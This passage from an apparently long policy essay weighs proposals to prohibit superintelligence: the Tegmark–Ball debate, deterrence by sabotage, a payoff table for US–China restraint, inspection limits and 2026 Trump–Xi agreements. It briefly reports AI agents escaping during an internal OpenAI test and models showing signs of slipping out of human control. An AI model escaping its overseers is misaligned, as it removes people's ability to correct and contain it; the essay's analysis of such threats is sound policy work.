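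This answers the complaint about definitions, but it makes the test harder to write. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators check specific claims about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, and do not ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. He asked what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that the government could set an overall limit on risk, such as the average number of flying hours before a failure, and let companies work out how to meet it. Nobody has the data to estimate such a number for superintelligence. Ball said he would support a concrete test if researchers could turn their worries into one, and he thought the leading companies would probably run it even if no law required it.

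Ball also argued that a ban would concentrate power. In his view, governments would have to authorise some group to build enough of a superintelligence to study its safety, and that group would have a monopoly, perhaps as part of a global cartel. Tegmark's licensing system would let any company with a good safety case compete, which should prevent a monopoly on sales. But Tegmark also wants rules on development, and if those rules allowed only a few laboratories to do the dangerous work, the system might not prevent a monopoly on research.

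Ball thought licensing was dangerous because established industries would use it to block competition. He said he would not be very worried if the Supreme Court had to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to vote 9–0 that a useful GPT-7 would not. But a real agency, he thought, would probably have a much broader remit, and a panel that included union representatives might reject the same model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that regulation could get very political. He proposed starting with a single requirement about overthrowing the government, which would keep the agency's remit narrow at first, but he could not promise that Congress would leave it that way.

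Ball feared a society in which a few people control AI, a protected middle class lives off its legal privileges and everyone else has little power over their own lives. He thought licensing would make this substantially more likely. Amodei fears something similar from governments and AI companies, but has concluded that both need more oversight.

Ball suspected that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would hold back a model anyway if it seemed likely to overthrow the US government, and would probably call the government. Tegmark again cited the makers of thalidomide, who had not foreseen the harm their drug would cause. The OpenAI incident has since exposed another weakness in Ball's argument, because the agents got out during an internal test, before any decision to release them.

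Tegmark got the history of thalidomide badly wrong. He told Ball that the drug had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual worldwide estimate is about 10,000 affected babies, and the FDA counted 17 in the United States. The FDA had never approved the drug. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety until doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. The American mothers had received it in trial samples or from other countries.

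The true story supports Tegmark's case for approval before sale better than his own version does, since a regulator who demanded evidence spared the country a disaster. It also supports his view that rules must cover development, because a trial caused some of the harm.

Ball gave his estimate of 0.01% when the host, Liron Shapira, asked him how likely it was that AI would take control of the world and kill large numbers of people. The 0.1% figure that also appears in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* came from Shapira and is ten times too high. According to The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to the debate, Ball later wrote on Twitter that he had made up his answer on the spot because he considered the concept unserious.

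Shapira thought the gap between this number and Tegmark's 90% explained most of their disagreement about policy. It doesn't explain all of it, because Ball's worries about monopoly and capture don't depend on his estimate, which he invented. But a higher estimate would make those risks easier to accept. Ball has changed his mind about AI risk before. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. After OpenAI released o1, he became more worried about biological and cyber attacks, and a year later he supported a narrower bill, SB 53.

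Ball generally wants society to gain experience with a technology, deal with harms through the courts and write standards afterwards. He acknowledged that lawsuits do not work for the worst catastrophes, and Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everybody were extinct. Ball expected safety standards to develop over a decade or more, possibly after superintelligence arrived. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he said some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years but still argued that democratic government was meant to be reactive, an approach that works only if people are still able to react after the first serious failure.

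### Deterrence by sabotage

A third proposal is closer to Tegmark's view of the threat but recommends a very different policy. Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale AI. They argued that any country's attempt to build superintelligence threatens all the others. A country that loses control of the AI puts everyone in danger, and one that keeps control may be able to dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

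The three called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model. If those failed, it could threaten to bomb the rival's data centres. They thought the great powers were already roughly in this position, and they wanted governments to make it more stable by agreeing on how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because it would invite such attacks.

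They also rejected a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They did not think a treaty would last without a threat to enforce it.

Tegmark argues that a government should refuse to build superintelligence because the system would overthrow it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue instead that a government will hold back because it expects a rival to attack the project. The threat of attack can deter even a government that is sure it can control superintelligence, whereas Tegmark's argument would not persuade such a government. But peace then depends on each side's judgement of what the other is doing inside its data centres, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

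Deterrence also needs a line that both sides can see. A secret project in the desert might provide one, but Amodei reported in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, in companies that also sell ordinary products. It is hard to say when in that gradual process Beijing or Washington would be justified in attacking the other's data centres. An agreed limit with inspections would be a clearer line, and the threat of sabotage could then give both governments a reason to keep to it.

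## Whether Washington and Beijing would each prohibit it

Tegmark expected the United States and China each to forbid uncontrollable AI at home out of self-interest, before agreeing on any joint limit. In his replies to readers of *The Hopium Wars*, he wrote that it was a mistake to expect either country to give up AGI only as part of a deal. Washington, he argued, has no interest in letting an American company build something that would remove it from power, and the Chinese Communist Party has the same reason to stop a Chinese company. Their regulators would then compare notes and harmonise standards, as drug and aviation regulators do. The two governments would also put pressure on everyone else, so that AI companies could not escape the rules by moving to a country with a weak or corrupt government. Tegmark described the result as a détente.

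Neither government has prohibited uncontrollable superintelligence. Tegmark's explanation in 2024 was that their leaders did not yet understand the payoffs, because a well-funded disinformation campaign had persuaded people that companies would learn to control AGI in time. His claim is about what governments will do once they share his view of the risk, so their current policies cannot refute it.

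At Sanders's panel in April 2026, Tegmark drew a comparison with the Cold War. According to the transcript published by Pekingnology, he said that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide and that the other side knew it too. This is a good example of enemies acting on a shared interest, but fear of nuclear war only kept the superpowers from using their weapons. They kept building them until they had more than 60,000 between them, whereas Tegmark needs governments not to build superintelligence at all. When Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, the treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's bases.

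### A payoff example

A simple game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how far self-interest might move the two governments toward prohibiting superintelligence. Suppose each government values building superintelligence first and keeping control of it at 1, and its rival doing the same at −2. Loss of control is worth −10 to everybody, whoever causes it. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives the average result for one government.

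| Chance of losing control | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, whoever races | 0 | −8.9 | −9.2 | −9.05 |
| 90% if both race, 80% if only one does | 0 | −7.8 | −8.4 | −9.05 |
| 0.1%, whoever races | 0 | 0.99 | −2.01 | −0.51 |

If the risk of losing control is 90%, a government whose rival holds back should hold back too, since it gets 0 instead of −8.9. If the rival races, racing is slightly better (−9.05 against −9.2), because there is still a small chance that someone keeps control, and the government would rather win the race in that case. Each side therefore needs some assurance that the other will hold back. This reason to race would disappear only if loss of control were certain. A ban at home would then leave a government no worse off, since both choices would give −10 against a racing rival.

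The second row allows for Tegmark's view that competition makes the danger worse. A country with no competitor might take more care. If that reduces the risk from 90% to 80%, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does, and with these payoffs even a reduction to 88% would be enough. This is the strongest argument for his claim that no agreement is needed.

If the risk is 0.1%, ten times Dean Ball's estimate, each government does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced. Above about 9%, neither government gains by racing if the other holds back. Tegmark therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone of his 90% estimate, as long as each government can count on the other to hold back.

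One reader of the essay argued that leaders may accept some chance of losing control if the alternative is that the other side takes over. The reader thought self-interest would be enough to make both sides abstain only if everyone knew that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable, and that otherwise each side would have to trust the other to apply its rules everywhere. Another reader, Akash, asked what America should do if there were compelling evidence that China was trying to get AGI as quickly as possible. Tegmark repeated that each country would abstain out of self-interest, but he did not say what to do if one of them disagreed.

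### "The Manhattan Trap"

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a related argument that does not depend only on loss of control. They called it "the Manhattan Trap", and AI Frontiers published a short version as *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). They argued that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as those who want to race believe, China would regard an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. If America avoided that, it would still have to solve the control problem in a hurry. And if it succeeded, a small group of Americans would command something stronger than the armed forces, and neither Congress nor the courts could restrain it.

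The first danger gives a government reason to hesitate even if it is confident it can control superintelligence. The last danger is a good reason for citizens and legislators to oppose a race, but it may not deter a president who expects to belong to the small group. It is even less likely to deter the Chinese Communist Party, which does not face competitive elections.

Katzke and Futerman described the situation as a "trust dilemma" (the first row of the table), in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only if they think the other is racing. They also argued that checks on the other side need not be perfect, because the worse a race would be, the more doubt a government can tolerate about whether the other is racing.

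The example supports them when the risk is high. At 90% risk, a government should hold back unless it is more than 98% sure that its rival is racing. That threshold falls to 69% at 30% risk and to 7% at 10% risk, where the government should hold back only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival is holding back too. If a government thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as losing control (−9 instead of −2), the threshold at 30% risk falls from 69% to about 40%. Two governments that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how much inspection is enough.

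### What Beijing appears to want

In 2024 Tegmark wrote that the Chinese leadership, if anything, seemed more concerned about extinction from AI than Western leaders were. The commenter Noosphere89 thought the evidence for this was fairly weak. More evidence has emerged since, though much of it concerns dangers other than extinction.

Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, the two Chinese scholars on Sanders's panel, both signed FLI's call for a prohibition. They are closer to policy than most academics, since Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng is a member. Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, or a practical method for doing it. Xue rejected the idea of a race between the two countries and proposed that they work together on safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

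Neither Zeng nor Xue said that Beijing would forbid superintelligence. Zeng hoped that scientists might eventually create a "super altruistic" one. When Sanders asked what China was doing about AI risks, Xue said that officials update provisional rules as the technology changes, work closely with companies, and are reluctant to punish heavily unless the danger to the public is clear. Chinese companies had also signed voluntary safety commitments. These measures are very different from Tegmark's licensing system.

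China regulates AI more than America does in several respects. Hyams (2026), a board member of a super PAC that campaigns for AI guardrails, pointed to restrictions on deepfakes, rules to protect children and a court ruling that companies cannot replace workers with AI in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. These measures are evidence that Beijing can discipline its companies, but they govern how people use AI and do not limit how capable it may become. China's 2023 rules for generative AI do not apply to systems that a company keeps from the public, and a company would probably develop superintelligence privately first.

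Tegmark also recounts, second-hand, that Elon Musk warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China instead of the Communist Party. Musk gave a similar account in public that July. The timing suggests that his warning did not prompt China to regulate AI, since the country's internet regulator published its draft rules on 11 April and Musk did not visit until the end of May. The final rules, published in July, were more lenient than the draft.

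Beijing could fear that AI threatens the party's rule without fearing the AI itself. According to Hyams, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued in September 2026 that AI threatened party rule and called for more control. But China also dismissed that month's American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). In her view, Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart. A government with that fear wants AI that obeys it, and might welcome a superintelligence if it believed its engineers could make it obey.

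Two months later, Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published an essay that came much closer to Tegmark's position. The essay, titled in English *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warns that the most advanced models are already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival. This is the best evidence so far that the idea has reached the party's leadership, though publishing a warning does not commit the government to anything.

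Chinese companies are trying to build the technology Tegmark expects Beijing to forbid. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

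The state has supported the industry too. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development and risks of "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese phrase can also mean ordinary general-purpose models. In 2025 a state-backed fund of about 60 billion yuan began investing in AI. If Chinese leaders already regarded superintelligence as a threat to the party, they would be unlikely to let a leading company like Alibaba announce it as a goal. They might still stop Alibaba from releasing a system nobody could control.

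### Secret projects and what inspectors could find

Many people in Washington do not think America should rely on Beijing's intentions. After Sanders announced his panel, Fox News reported that he was facing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials. The Washington Post's editorial writers, who opposed his approach, noted that Xue and Zeng wanted the United Nations to help set guardrails.

Treasury Secretary Bessent objected that only the United States should set the global standard. His objection concerns who writes the rules and doesn't address whether superintelligence can be controlled. Tegmark's proposal also partly avoids the objection, because each country would start with its own law. At the panel, Krueger responded to the claim that China would never stop by saying he did not believe the US government had ever told China that AI could kill everyone and proposed stopping together.

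However, one reader of *The Hopium Wars* pointed out that either country could pass laws imposing safety standards on consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its armed forces. Tegmark expects commanders to avoid anything they cannot control, but a general who believed that a military laboratory could control AGI would not have that reason to avoid it.

Katzke and Futerman thought intelligence agencies would notice a secret superintelligence project, because it would need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and leading researchers would have to move to wherever the work was. They proposed combining this surveillance with outside audits of how companies use their computing power and with mechanisms built into the chips. They expected these measures together to make secret development extremely difficult without exposing much other sensitive information.

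These methods work best for finding a large new facility and less well for establishing what happens inside a known one. A company can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions and to train its next model, and satellite images cannot show which it is doing. In April 2025 Katzke and Futerman expected infrastructure for superintelligence to look very different from infrastructure for ordinary AI. That expectation is harder to defend now that companies with ordinary products are also automating their own research. Inspectors would need access to records of what the chips were doing, and military laboratories would be the least likely to grant it.

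Inspectors inside China could also miss Chinese work abroad. Hyams cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, which should make large Chinese projects easier to find. But Chinese companies have rented chips in foreign data centres. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Hyams argues that China would probably slow down if America did, because its companies learn so much from American models. This would give inspectors more time, but China may still build superintelligence eventually.

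The task would also get harder over time. Another reader of Tegmark's essay expected research to continue even if every government stopped large training runs. He thought better methods and cheaper chips could, within ten years, bring self-improving AI within reach of small private data centres and then of home computers. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller machines and keep inspecting one another's secret military sites, and he did not believe they would do it. If he is right, inspections could delay superintelligence for some years but could not enforce a permanent ban. That might still be enough for Tegmark, who wants the ban to last only until someone learns how to control superintelligence.

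### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Katzke and Futerman recommended that the two countries begin with a dialogue on superintelligence, and thought Trump's unusual style of foreign policy might suit the task. The two countries now have a dialogue, at least in name. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, first in Beijing, then in Washington and Shenzhen. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) said the May meeting had helped give the two governments a more practical framework for talking about AI.

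In September the two leaders set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. Despite its name, the dialogue therefore covers all AI, including the AI that Tegmark wants to encourage. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report.

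An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and it doesn't limit what either side may build. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also ruled out anything resembling joint control. He wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance and that America rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

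Bessent, who had criticised Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists, became one of the administration's main advocates of talking to Beijing. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead.

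After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He first said the agreement covered "any" military decision that AI makes, then said it covered "major" military actions, which would be a much narrower promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement shows that the two leaders can agree not to hand certain decisions to AI while they compete over chips and trade. But it restricts how armed forces use AI and would allow either country to develop a superintelligence.

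Xi used the Shenzhen meeting to call for coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by making this appeal, since China is behind and would benefit if America slowed down. Even so, an American president who wanted a limit could test whether Xi means it. Bessent expected the two leaders to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

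### Bills in Congress

Congress could ban superintelligence without waiting for Beijing, as Tegmark recommends. The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September would do so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three other major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, leaving the decision to officials instead of banning superintelligence outright.

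Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the licensing system Tegmark proposed in 2023, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would do more to control development by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
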